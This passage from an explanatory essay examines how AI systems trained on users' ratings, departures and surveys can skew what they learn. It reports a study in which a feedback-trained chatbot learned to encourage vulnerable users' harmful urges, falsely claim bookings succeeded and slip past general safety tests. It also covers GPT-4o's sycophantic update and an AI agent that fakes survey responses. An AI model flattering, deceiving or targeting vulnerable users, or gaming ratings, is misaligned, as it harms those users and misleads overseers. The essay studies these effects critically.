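These models have only one system, so users who leave it are no longer observed. Narang and colleagues study a market in which users who dislike one system go to another. With probability $\tau$ a user picks a favourite system out of habit or loyalty, and otherwise picks whichever is most accurate for them. Each system learns only from the users who pick it.

They prove that for any $\tau$ of at least one half, there are markets in which a system fits its own users perfectly but does arbitrarily badly on the whole population, even though some model would serve everyone well. They call this the overspecialisation trap. For example, one assistant could learn a value of +1 for bluntness from users who like it, while its rival learned −1 from the others. Every user might be content, but neither company could learn from its own data what the whole population wants.

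The researchers' remedy is for a system to send sample queries to competing models and train on their answers alongside its own users' data. In a test on US census data, this raised one system's accuracy on the full population from about 60% to 78%. In another run, accuracy levelled off after 50 to 100 queries. However, the researchers had to simulate users' loyalties by clustering similar people together. The method also relies on competing models having learned correctly from their own users, so the system would copy their mistakes about people missing from its own data.

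### Departures from real products

The best measurement of unequal departures comes from *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. Some of the researchers work at Amazon Music. They counted users as having left after 30 days without activity. Close to half of those who mainly played niche items left, compared with a quarter of those who mainly played popular ones. Niche listeners may differ in other ways that make them leave, so this doesn't prove that poor recommendations were the cause.

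Shashidhar and colleagues fitted a model to these data in which the niche group eventually disappears, but that long-run collapse is simulated. The niche group starts to decline once the popular group's share exceeds a threshold, which is lower when the two groups look more alike to the system. In one simulated case the threshold was 35%, so even an evenly split population lost its niche users. In another, both groups used the system more at first, but the threshold meanwhile fell from 53% to 49%, and the popular group, which had a 50% share, then displaced the niche group.

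There is much less evidence for AI assistants. Futurism's *Humongous Numbers of People Are Uninstalling ChatGPT as Anti-OpenAI Sentiment Surges* cites data showing that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before on 28 February 2026, after OpenAI agreed to supply the US Department of Defense. The News' *ChatGPT or ‘QuitGPT’?* (2026) reported that a boycott campaign called QuitGPT had already been urging people to leave, partly over political donations by OpenAI's president. In Ali and colleagues' experiments, ratings from liberals and conservatives produced measurably different models, so losing more users from one political side could change what a model learns. But the uninstall figures don't show who left or whether they came back.

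Any effect was probably small at first. Alberto (2026) calculated in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* that even 10 million departures would be only about 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. If users had been evenly split on some question and everyone who left had been on the same side, that side's share would have fallen from 50% to about 49.4%. Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that by June ChatGPT's market share had dropped below half, while it still had over a billion monthly users. Market share can also fall because rivals attract new users, even if no one leaves.

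The episode casts doubt on these models' assumption that the mix of newcomers stays the same. The News reported that ChatGPT downloads fell 13% on the same Saturday, so bad publicity may change who arrives as well as who leaves. In the bluntness example, a company could avoid the drift by learning only from newcomers, who are evenly split. But this would fail if people who expected to dislike the assistant never tried it.

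Opinions don't always affect who stays. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of Brexit discussions on Reddit, found that whether people stayed depended on how active they were and how many others they talked to. Once it accounted for both, the polarity of their views had no significant association with staying. Even so, the people who remained were an unusually active minority who were not much like the wider population.

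Dissatisfied people may also stay and adapt. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) examined Community Notes, a system in which volunteers rate notes that add context to social media posts. After a scoring change in October 2022, raters with minority views moved closer to the majority. Others stay and protest. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) describes users who campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o.

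### If the learner could foresee departures

The assistant in the bluntness example gains nothing by driving people away, because each retraining minimises error only for the current users. Suppose instead that the assistant can predict departures and tries to minimise its average error over many rounds.

The assistant could move straight from an exact tie to +1. The gentle users' loss would rise to 4, and the average error would double from 1 to 2. But only 2% of the gentle users would stay, along with all the blunt users, so the average error would fall to 1.14 in the second round and 0.89 in the third. By the sixth round, the assistant's total error would be lower than if it had stayed at 0. Moving to −1 would work equally well, so any small advantage, such as one group being cheaper to serve, could decide which group the assistant drove away.

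Trying to maximise the number of users would have the same result and require less foresight. The assistant keeps about 736 of its 2,000 users for the next round at 0, and about 1,018 at +1. A company that repeatedly tested versions of the assistant and kept whichever retained more people could arrive at +1 without anyone planning to get rid of the other users. *A Market for Accuracy* (2025) studies providers that aim directly at market share. It notes that such a market can settle into several outcomes, and that which one it reaches can depend on the providers' starting models and the order in which they update.

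Foresight could also help keep people from leaving. Zhang and colleagues propose using a model of departures to find decisions that preserve each group's share, but someone could use the same model to search for decisions that drive out a chosen group. Path-specific training would give the assistant no credit for gains that come from departures. This would stop it from jumping to +1 at a tie but wouldn't stop the drift from 0.05 to 0.62 in the table.

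## Chat models trained on their users' ratings

A chatbot that learns to please the users whose approval is easiest to win can skew the ratings it is trained on, even if no users leave. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are attractive training data because they are free, unlike ratings from paid annotators, and come from the people the product is meant to serve. But users sometimes reward sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter them or agree with them even when they are wrong. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a reward model trained on people's preferences learns the link between agreement and approval, and further training then exploits it. Larger models can be more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what a user believes.

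### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this can go with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the replies, because using real people would have been expensive and perhaps unethical. In each round, they collected new conversations, picked out those with especially good or bad ratings, and trained the chatbot towards the well-rated replies and away from the badly rated ones. They repeated this with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped improving. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which can learn from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, while standard RLHF needs comparisons between replies.

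The experiment used about 128,000 starting prompts, divided among four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | Starting prompts | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 76,800 | Supporting a harmful urge, such as drug use | Encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
| Help with bookings | 12,800 | Not mentioning that a booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
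| Advice on a risky choice | 25,600 | Getting the user to take the risk | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | 12,800 | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In the booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice conversations are less realistic. In those conversations, simulated users who took the risk had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings of the chatbot.

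At first the chatbot behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. It could discover what users rewarded only through random variation in its replies, yet it became harmful within a few rounds. The same training also made Google's Gemma-2 models more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters.

### Why 2% of users is enough

In these first runs, every user's ratings rewarded bad behaviour. This is implausible for the therapy-style conversations, since many people would prefer honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore divided these users into a vulnerable group, who rewarded encouragement of their harmful urges, and an independent group, who didn't. Each user's background description contained hints about which group they were in.

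Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could also recognise them from cues other than a description that called them gullible. The effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller percentages.

The majority doesn't prevent this, because a chatbot that can tell the groups apart can give them different replies to rate. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and 90% of them approve of encouragement while 20% approve of sober advice. For everyone else, the figures are 10% and 60%. If the chatbot had to treat everyone alike, sober advice would get 59.2% approval overall and encouragement 11.6%. But if it encourages only the vulnerable users and gives everyone else sober advice, it gets 60.6%. The size of the vulnerable group affects how much the chatbot gains, and probably how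 quickly training finds the strategy, but not which reply the group rates highest.

### Remedies that failed and tests that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when such examples made up 75% of the data.

They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and in another version they trained the chatbot against the rejected replies. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.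 In the therapy-style and political conversations, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that got through.

The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ at all. This is unsurprising if the chatbot behaves badly only in response to certain cues, because a general test is unlikely to contain them. Adding safety data improved the test scores but did not fix the behaviour in the therapy-style conversations, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked.

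A developer can instead have another model check replies to the prompts used in training. In this experiment, such checks caught the blatant behaviour in the therapy-style and political conversations but could miss the subtler steering in the other two. Outsiders usually can't run these checks because they don't have the training prompts.

The researchers also asked one of the trained chatbots to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and often showed a willingness to deceive people for their own benefit. Williams and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply. So the experiment shows that training rewarded influencing users, but leaves open whether any of that influence was deliberate.

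### From simulated users to real raters

All the models in the experiment date from 2024. The users were simulated and rated replies as the researchers had set them up to, so the results can show what training can do if some people would reward encouragement of a drug habit, but not how many real people would. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others in which real people rated answers to factual and programming questions. It found that RLHF can teach a model to mislead its raters.

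Paid annotators are harder to target than users. The model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on average across all annotators. Williams and colleagues note an exception for annotators who chat with the model themselves, since the conversation can reveal something about them. A trick that works on annotators may also fail on the public, because the annotators can be an unusual group. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that about half of OpenAI's annotators were from the Philippines or Bangladesh. They also describe ChatGPT asking its users to choose between two replies. Those users may already have told it a great deal about themselves.

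### When winning a rating is like changing a respondent

The chatbot in the experiment could not influence who its users were. It learned which users it could get high ratings from and how to get them. How the developer uses the ratings determines whether this has the same effect on the learned values as changing the respondents.

In the earlier example, ten people preferred blunt criticism to gentle by six to four, and replacing two of them reversed the result. Now suppose the original ten stay, but compliments in the gentle replies lead two people who prefer blunt criticism to choose the gentle version. The reward model again receives four votes for blunt and six for gentle, so it learns the same scores as it did after the replacement. An audit of who responded could detect the replacements but not the compliments' influence.

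Targeting can distort the ratings without changing who uses the chatbot or what they think of a given reply, because it determines who rates each kind of reply. In the calculation above, the chatbot encourages only vulnerable users, 90% of whom approve, and gives sober advice to everyone else, 60% of whom approve. Suppose the developer then pools these ratings to train a new reward model that is given the replies but not the cues about the users. Encouragement will appear to be the better reply, by 90% to 60%, because the people who would have disliked it never received it.

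The effect is limited to the vulnerable users if each person's ratings influence only the replies that person gets. The system still serves them badly, but what it learns about everyone else is unaffected. In the experiment, the chatbot treated the majority normally, so the harm would reach the majority only if someone reused the ratings as though they applied to everybody.

### Training on hearts from real users

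Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on ratings from real users at Meta. They built a reward model to predict whether a user would mark a reply with a heart, and combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot in a live test, with at least a million prompts for each. One was trained without the heart score, and the other two gave it a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

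The highest weight raised the rate of hearts by 28%, but users give a heart to only about one message in a thousand, so the gain was about 280 hearts per million messages. The average helpfulness score fell by 16%. The lower weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and lowered average helpfulness by 4%.

The trained chatbots were more cheerful and said goodbye more often. Users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. In the version with the highest weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still typing. This is far milder than encouraging drug use, but in both cases training reinforced behavior that won approval without improving the reply.

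Hearts also come disproportionately from certain uses, including bonding with the AI and personal writing. If companionship chats made up 10% of messages and attracted hearts five times as often as other messages, they would supply 36% of all hearts. In Meta's test, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, so another round of training on hearts would probably give those uses even more influence. The mix of people giving hearts can therefore change even if the same people keep using the product. Han and colleagues also found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, so the people who rate the next version may be those who liked the last one.

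### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for most ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

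OpenAI's shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to OpenAI's fuller account, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and reported no test separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

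Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But such trials are judged partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just rewarded the model for improving, so a model that had learned to win ratings by flattery would probably pass. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

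OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that people like at first and later regret, but people who have come to depend on a chatbot may report high satisfaction for years. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

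Meta's later work gives users' reactions a smaller role. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger in *CharacterFlywheel*. Their main reward came from trained annotators. They tried predicting several user reactions but used only two to help select training examples: whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up. They also capped any one character's share of the training conversations at 3%, so that a few popular characters couldn't dominate.

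Comparing two sets of raters also exposed a version of the chatbot that had gone wrong. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored the twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal testers' conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two reward models, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning. This check seems sensible because it includes a group the chatbot hasn't been specifically trained to please. But they still judge success by how much people use the product over seven days, and a chatbot that made its users dependent could score very well on that measure.

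### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, which *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) called a big surprise. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) described users mourning models that had served them as therapists, friends and romantic partners. One Reddit post, which credited GPT-4o with helping its writer through anxiety and depression, received 10,000 upvotes (quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*). That Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring the model back, and paying users regained access within days. He admitted that removing it so abruptly had been a mistake (*GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT*).

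OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It also said that feedback from the users who had wanted GPT-4o back had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. So people who had grown attached to one model influenced the design of its successors. Some of the changes were optional settings for warmth and tone, which gave those users what they wanted without imposing it on others. But OpenAI also mentioned improvements to the models' personality, which could affect everyone.

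Protests over GPT-4o started again. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate the model. More than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters, and a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures by October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

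The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people wanted GPT-4o. As the protesters pointed out, free users couldn't select it, and ChatGPT kept moving paying users to GPT-5, so they had to switch back manually. If one user in twenty was paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had a choice. In September 2025, users had also noticed that ChatGPT answered some emotional or sensitive messages with a different model even when they had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI said this was a safety measure. OpenAI's settings therefore affected the number it gave as a reason for retiring the model. The petition's signatures, however, equal only about 0.005% of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in April 2025.

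### What a developer can learn from attached users

The protests show that some people valued GPT-4o very highly, but not what most users wanted, because people who disliked it had no reason to protest and may already have left. The protests also can't show what the protesters would have wanted if they had spent the previous year with a different chatbot.

One reason to discount users' wishes is that OpenAI uses their ratings to help train its models. If training selects for whatever makes people approve, their later approval partly measures how well the training worked, and using it to design the next model would count the same influence twice. Users can also approve of a model that harms them. 量子位 reports that families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and that seven further lawsuits in November accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions in long conversations. These are allegations,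 but they concern the kind of attachment that would produce good ratings and loyal users.

Some of the case for discounting rests on confusing two versions of GPT-4o, though. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says that many users had become attached to a style OpenAI had called overly flattering. But OpenAI was describing the April update, which it had withdrawn months before the protests. In July 2026, a coalition of GPT-4o's supporters asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version, which predates that update. The ordinary model may well have been sycophantic too, but OpenAI's verdict on the update doesn't prove that flattery won over GPT-4o's admirers.

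Users also had reasons for their attachment that don't depend on flattery. 量子位 describes a study of nearly 1,500 posts, which found that some people needed the model for their work and others saw it as a unique companion. It also cites reports of autistic users who relied on the model to understand and express their feelings. Altman's explanation for the attachment, according to Techzine, was that some users said nobody had ever supported them before. That is a reason to take their loss seriously, even if it may also be a reason to worry about them.

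If a developer ignored everyone its product had influenced, it would have to ignore nearly all experienced users, including those who had only learned what the product was good for. Running an old model also costs money, and a company that wants to retire one can always use manipulation as an excuse to discount the remaining users. That would be another way for the company to choose its respondents.

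The users' wishes seem to be good evidence about what they would lose but weak evidence about how chatbots in general should behave. A developer can respond to the loss by keeping the old model available, or at least giving people time to adjust, without training its successors to resemble it. Anthropic has moved in this direction by promising in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and by keeping Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026.

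To learn more about the preference, a developer could randomly give new users either a warm assistant or a plainer one, wait several months, and then let everyone try both. If most people preferred whichever they had started with, the preference would mainly reflect what they were used to. If both groups preferred the warm one, that would be much better evidence that people want warmth, although it wouldn't settle whether a developer should satisfy that wish. The test would miss anyone who had quit, so researchers would have to follow up with them too. Outside researchers who want to include GPT-4o don't have long, because OpenAI plans to close standard access to the remaining versions for developers on 14 January 2027.

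## Surveys and public consultations on AI values

Ratings from a chatbot's users leave out everyone who has never used it or has stopped using it. A company can use a survey or public consultation to ask those people directly how an AI should behave. It has to decide whom to invite, what to ask and how to combine the answers. In several recent consultations, an AI did part of this work.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

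In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited members of the American public to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The rules were for Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares responses against a written list of principles, called a constitution, and learns to produce responses that fit the principles better. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues believe the result was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

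A survey company supplied 1,002 adults who matched the US population on age, gender, income and region, but its tools didn't let the researchers balance the sample by race. The researchers also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had run into data problems. They assumed the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But by that figure, the filter could have excluded about two in five adults, and people unfamiliar with chatbots may well want different things from them.

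The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers provided 21 examples to start, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, which left 275. They also removed some that a constitution couldn't put into practice, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Impracticality is a good reason not to train on a statement, but removing it also meant that nobody learned how many people agreed with it.

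To choose among the 275, Huang and colleagues used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes, and each statement $s$ received the product of the groups' rates of agreement:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

A statement scores 0.81 if 90% of each group agrees with it, but 0.69 if 99% of one group and 70% of the other agree. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. The statement scoring 0.69 would therefore be excluded, even if the group with 99% agreement made up 90% of the participants, so that overall agreement was 96%.

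The formula doesn't use group sizes. Recruiting twice as many people from one group would leave every score the same, as long as the software still found the same groups. This protects the result from the kind of change in who responds that reversed the vote on blunt criticism. But a faction that votes alike might form its own group. If almost none of its members agreed with a statement, the statement's score would be close to zero no matter how many other people agreed with it.

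Researchers then merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did equally well on language and maths tests, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, that model explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other refused to answer.

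On a test built from opinion polls, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give opinions more often, probably as a result of the principles about impartiality. If so, the model was doing what people had asked for. People can want an assistant that stays out of politics, so a model can follow the public's wishes about AI without sharing the public's opinions on other subjects.

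The public model was an experiment, but it had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights from this research to Claude's constitution. Consultation on the current constitution has been narrower. According to W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, the readers who gave feedback included philosophers, legal scholars, AI researchers and two Catholic priests. Amanda Askell, the constitution's primary author, hopes to include the major religious groups and political perspectives in the United States, and then other countries. She mentions a criticism that Claude avoids religion when it discusses grief, although acknowledging their tradition would help many religious people.

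### Ranking answers for OpenAI

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger process with about as many participants. Participants in the larger process lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and had to be able to read English. OpenAI acknowledges that the English requirement and its other criteria introduced selection bias.

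Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, with four AI-written responses to each. Participants ranked the responses, explained their choices and wrote criteria for judging them. They didn't read the Model Spec. Three of the four responses were meant to cover a realistic range of opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. A participant who wanted a different response could say so in the comments but couldn't rank it.

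OpenAI also had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The figure is an imperfect measure of support for the Model Spec's rules, because the model had already been trained on data about human preferences. OpenAI says this probably affected how it interpreted the rules.

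The company tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a researcher read the feedback and proposed changes, and a model judged whether participants' written explanations supported them. In the other, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes and kept those that made the ranking model agree more closely with the participants. The second method is cheaper to run on a large scale, but if the ranking model has misread a good rule, a change that corrects the misreading will look like a change the public wanted. It also missed some subtleties. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want a response to take account of indirect signs of suicidal intent, and the model did not.

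OpenAI's staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They considered risks that a person ranking single responses wouldn't see, such as the use of permissive rules for mass political persuasion. But OpenAI didn't check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also concentrated on preferences that most participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. Who takes part matters most where people disagree, so this first attempt avoided the cases in which different participants would have changed the result.

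### Claude interviews Claude's users

Researchers can't use a survey with fixed answers to ask people what they meant, and human interviewers are expensive. Anthropic therefore built Anthropic Interviewer, a version of its chatbot Claude that conducts interviews, and tested it in 2025 on 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. That December it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part over one week. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on the resulting 80,508 interviews, held in 70 languages with people from 159 countries.

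Claude was involved at almost every stage, and only its users were invited. It asked a fixed set of questions and wrote its own follow-ups. It then sorted each person's main wish into one of nine categories, labelled their worries and picked out representative quotations, which people checked for identifying details. According to Particle News, Claude also helped reduce 112,846 responses to the final 80,508, which would mean about 29% were discarded.

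Follow-up questions can change which of a person's values gets recorded. In interviews conducted by Claude, many people first said they wanted to be more productive. When Claude asked what that would make possible for them, some said they wanted more time with their families. Anthropic treats this as their underlying wish. It may be, and a good human interviewer would probably have asked the same question. But an interviewer who asked "What would you do at work with the extra time?" might have recorded a wish for better work instead.

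The respondents were also unusual. Nearly half lived in North America or Western Europe, while about 2.5% lived in sub-Saharan Africa. Overall, 67% viewed AI positively, but Anthropic says its users are probably skewed towards early adopters who are excited by new technology. People who had tried Claude and disliked it were less likely to have an account or to spend time talking to it about their hopes. Anthropic says these interviews help shape how it builds Claude, so the views of those who stayed can influence the next version, much as in the models in which users leave.

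Anthropic (2026) also surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, including people who don't use AI. The polling company YouGov recruited them from its online panel in November and December 2025 and weighted the results to match the census. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses and 46% worried about becoming unable to think without AI. Among people who didn't use AI at all, the figures were 70% and 62%. A company that surveyed only its heaviest users would therefore have found both worries to be less common.

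The two groups did agree on some things. Among the 6% or so of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home, 74% wanted the government to be involved in AI, compared with 71% of the whole sample. A biased sample therefore gives a biased answer to a question only when whatever makes people respond is related to how they would answer it.

### The arithmetic of unequal response

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng gave this condition an exact form in 2018. Suppose a population has $N$ people and $n$ of them respond. Let $Y_i$ be person $i$'s answer, and let $R_i$ be 1 if they respond and 0 if they don't. Then

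$$\bar Y_{\text{respondents}}-\bar Y_{\text{population}}=\rho_{R,Y}\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma_Y$$

Here $\rho_{R,Y}$ is the correlation across the population between whether a person responds and their answer, and $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the answers. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of respondents, however they came to respond.

To derive it, let $f=n/N$ be the fraction who respond. The respondents' average is the population average of $R_iY_i$ divided by $f$. Subtracting $\bar Y$ gives the covariance of $R$ and $Y$ divided by $f$. The covariance equals $\rho_{R,Y}\,\sigma_R\,\sigma_Y$, and because $R$ is always 0 or 1, $\sigma_R=\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Dividing $\sigma_R$ by $f$ gives $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}=\sqrt{(N-n)/n}$.

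Suppose one million people are evenly split on whether an AI should report crimes to the police. If 1.1% of supporters and 0.9% of opponents respond to a survey, there are 5,500 answers in favour and 4,500 against, so measured support is 55%. The correlation between supporting the policy and responding is only about 0.01. To get the error, multiply it by the square root of the ratio of non-respondents to respondents, which is $\sqrt{99}$ or about 9.95, and by the standard deviation of opinions (coded as 0 or 1), which is 0.5. The result is about 0.05, or five percentage points.

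More responses don't help if the two sides still respond at the same rates:

| Population | Responses | Support found | Usual margin of error | Actual error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 55% | ±3.1 points | 5 points |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 55% | ±1.0 points | 5 points |
| 100 million | 1 million | 55% | ±0.1 points | 5 points |

The usual margin of error accounts only for chance in drawing a random sample. A larger sample shrinks this margin, which makes the survey look more precise, but it doesn't reduce the error from unequal response rates. Reminders don't reduce it either if they double both rates, since 2.2% and 1.8% still give a result of 55%.

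A random sample of 100 people, all of whom answered, would also typically be wrong by about five points, so the 10,000 responses are only as accurate as 100 from a random sample. Meng made the same comparison for the 2016 US presidential election. He estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding to a large survey and saying one would vote for Donald Trump. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

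The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's survey of Americans, which has a stated national margin of error of ±0.6 percentage points. The United States has roughly 270 million people aged 16 and over, so the square-root term is about 72. If weighting left a correlation of 0.001 between taking part and the answer to an evenly divided question, the error would be about 3.6 points. Nobody can measure that correlation from the responses alone, because it also depends on what people who didn't take part would have said.

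A system could therefore steer the result toward a particular answer without changing anyone's mind or excluding anyone. In the example, it would only have to make supporters slightly more likely to respond than opponents, perhaps by sending the invitation when more supporters are online. A difference of two people in a thousand is enough, and an organiser would probably not notice it.

### Answers written by AI

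Meng's identity assumes that every response comes from a member of the population, which is no longer certain in online surveys. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a program trained to recognise AI-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% had used a language model. In a later study the researchers estimated the share at around 30%, and found that it fell by about half when they asked workers not to use a language model and made copying and pasting harder. Language models are good at summaries, so fewer workers may use them for a question that takes one click to answer.

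In 2025, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested whether an AI agent could complete surveys without a person. He built the agent from a language model and a prompt of about 500 words. It adopted an age, education and set of political views, kept track of its earlier answers, paused for as long as a person with that profile would need to read each question, and made occasional typing mistakes in open-ended answers. It passed 99.8% of attention checks, which are trick questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots.

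Each fake response from an AI agent cost about five cents. Westwood calculated that adding between 10 and 52 of them to any of seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election would have changed which candidate was ahead. So few were needed because the polls were close. In a poll of 1,500 people, a one-point lead is 15 answers, so 16 fake answers for the trailing candidate would reverse it for 80 cents. The study shows that an agent can do this, but it doesn't measure how many survey responses already come from agents.

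A few participants may be able to sway a consultation on AI values even when it collects many votes, because each participant sees only some of the statements. If the 38,252 votes in the 2023 consultation were spread evenly across statements and between two opinion groups of equal size, each statement received about 140 votes, 70 from each group. A statement that 63 people in one group and 57 in the other agreed with would score 0.73 and enter the constitution. If two fake participants joined the second group and voted against it, its score would fall to 0.71, below the cut-off.

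People who check an AI's work may also accept its mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who had expressed favourable views of AI in an earlier survey accepted more of the wrong figures than sceptics did. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic did. People also made fewer corrections when correcting took extra work, and bonus payments made no consistent difference.

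The original survey sample matched the US population on age, sex and ethnicity, so a group of reviewers can be demographically representative and still trust AI too much. Beck and colleagues suggest measuring reviewers' attitudes to AI and choosing a varied group. The task had right answers, which opinions about values usually don't, so a reviewer has even less to check against if Claude assigns someone's wish to the wrong category.

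### When a model learns from its own answers

If a company trains its next model on a survey that its current model has partly answered, the current model's values can carry over to the next one. How long they last depends on how the model answers.

Suppose a model writes a fraction $a$ of the responses and picks each answer as often as it believes people would. Let $h$ be the true share of people who favour something and $m_t$ the share that the model in round $t$ believes. The next model then learns

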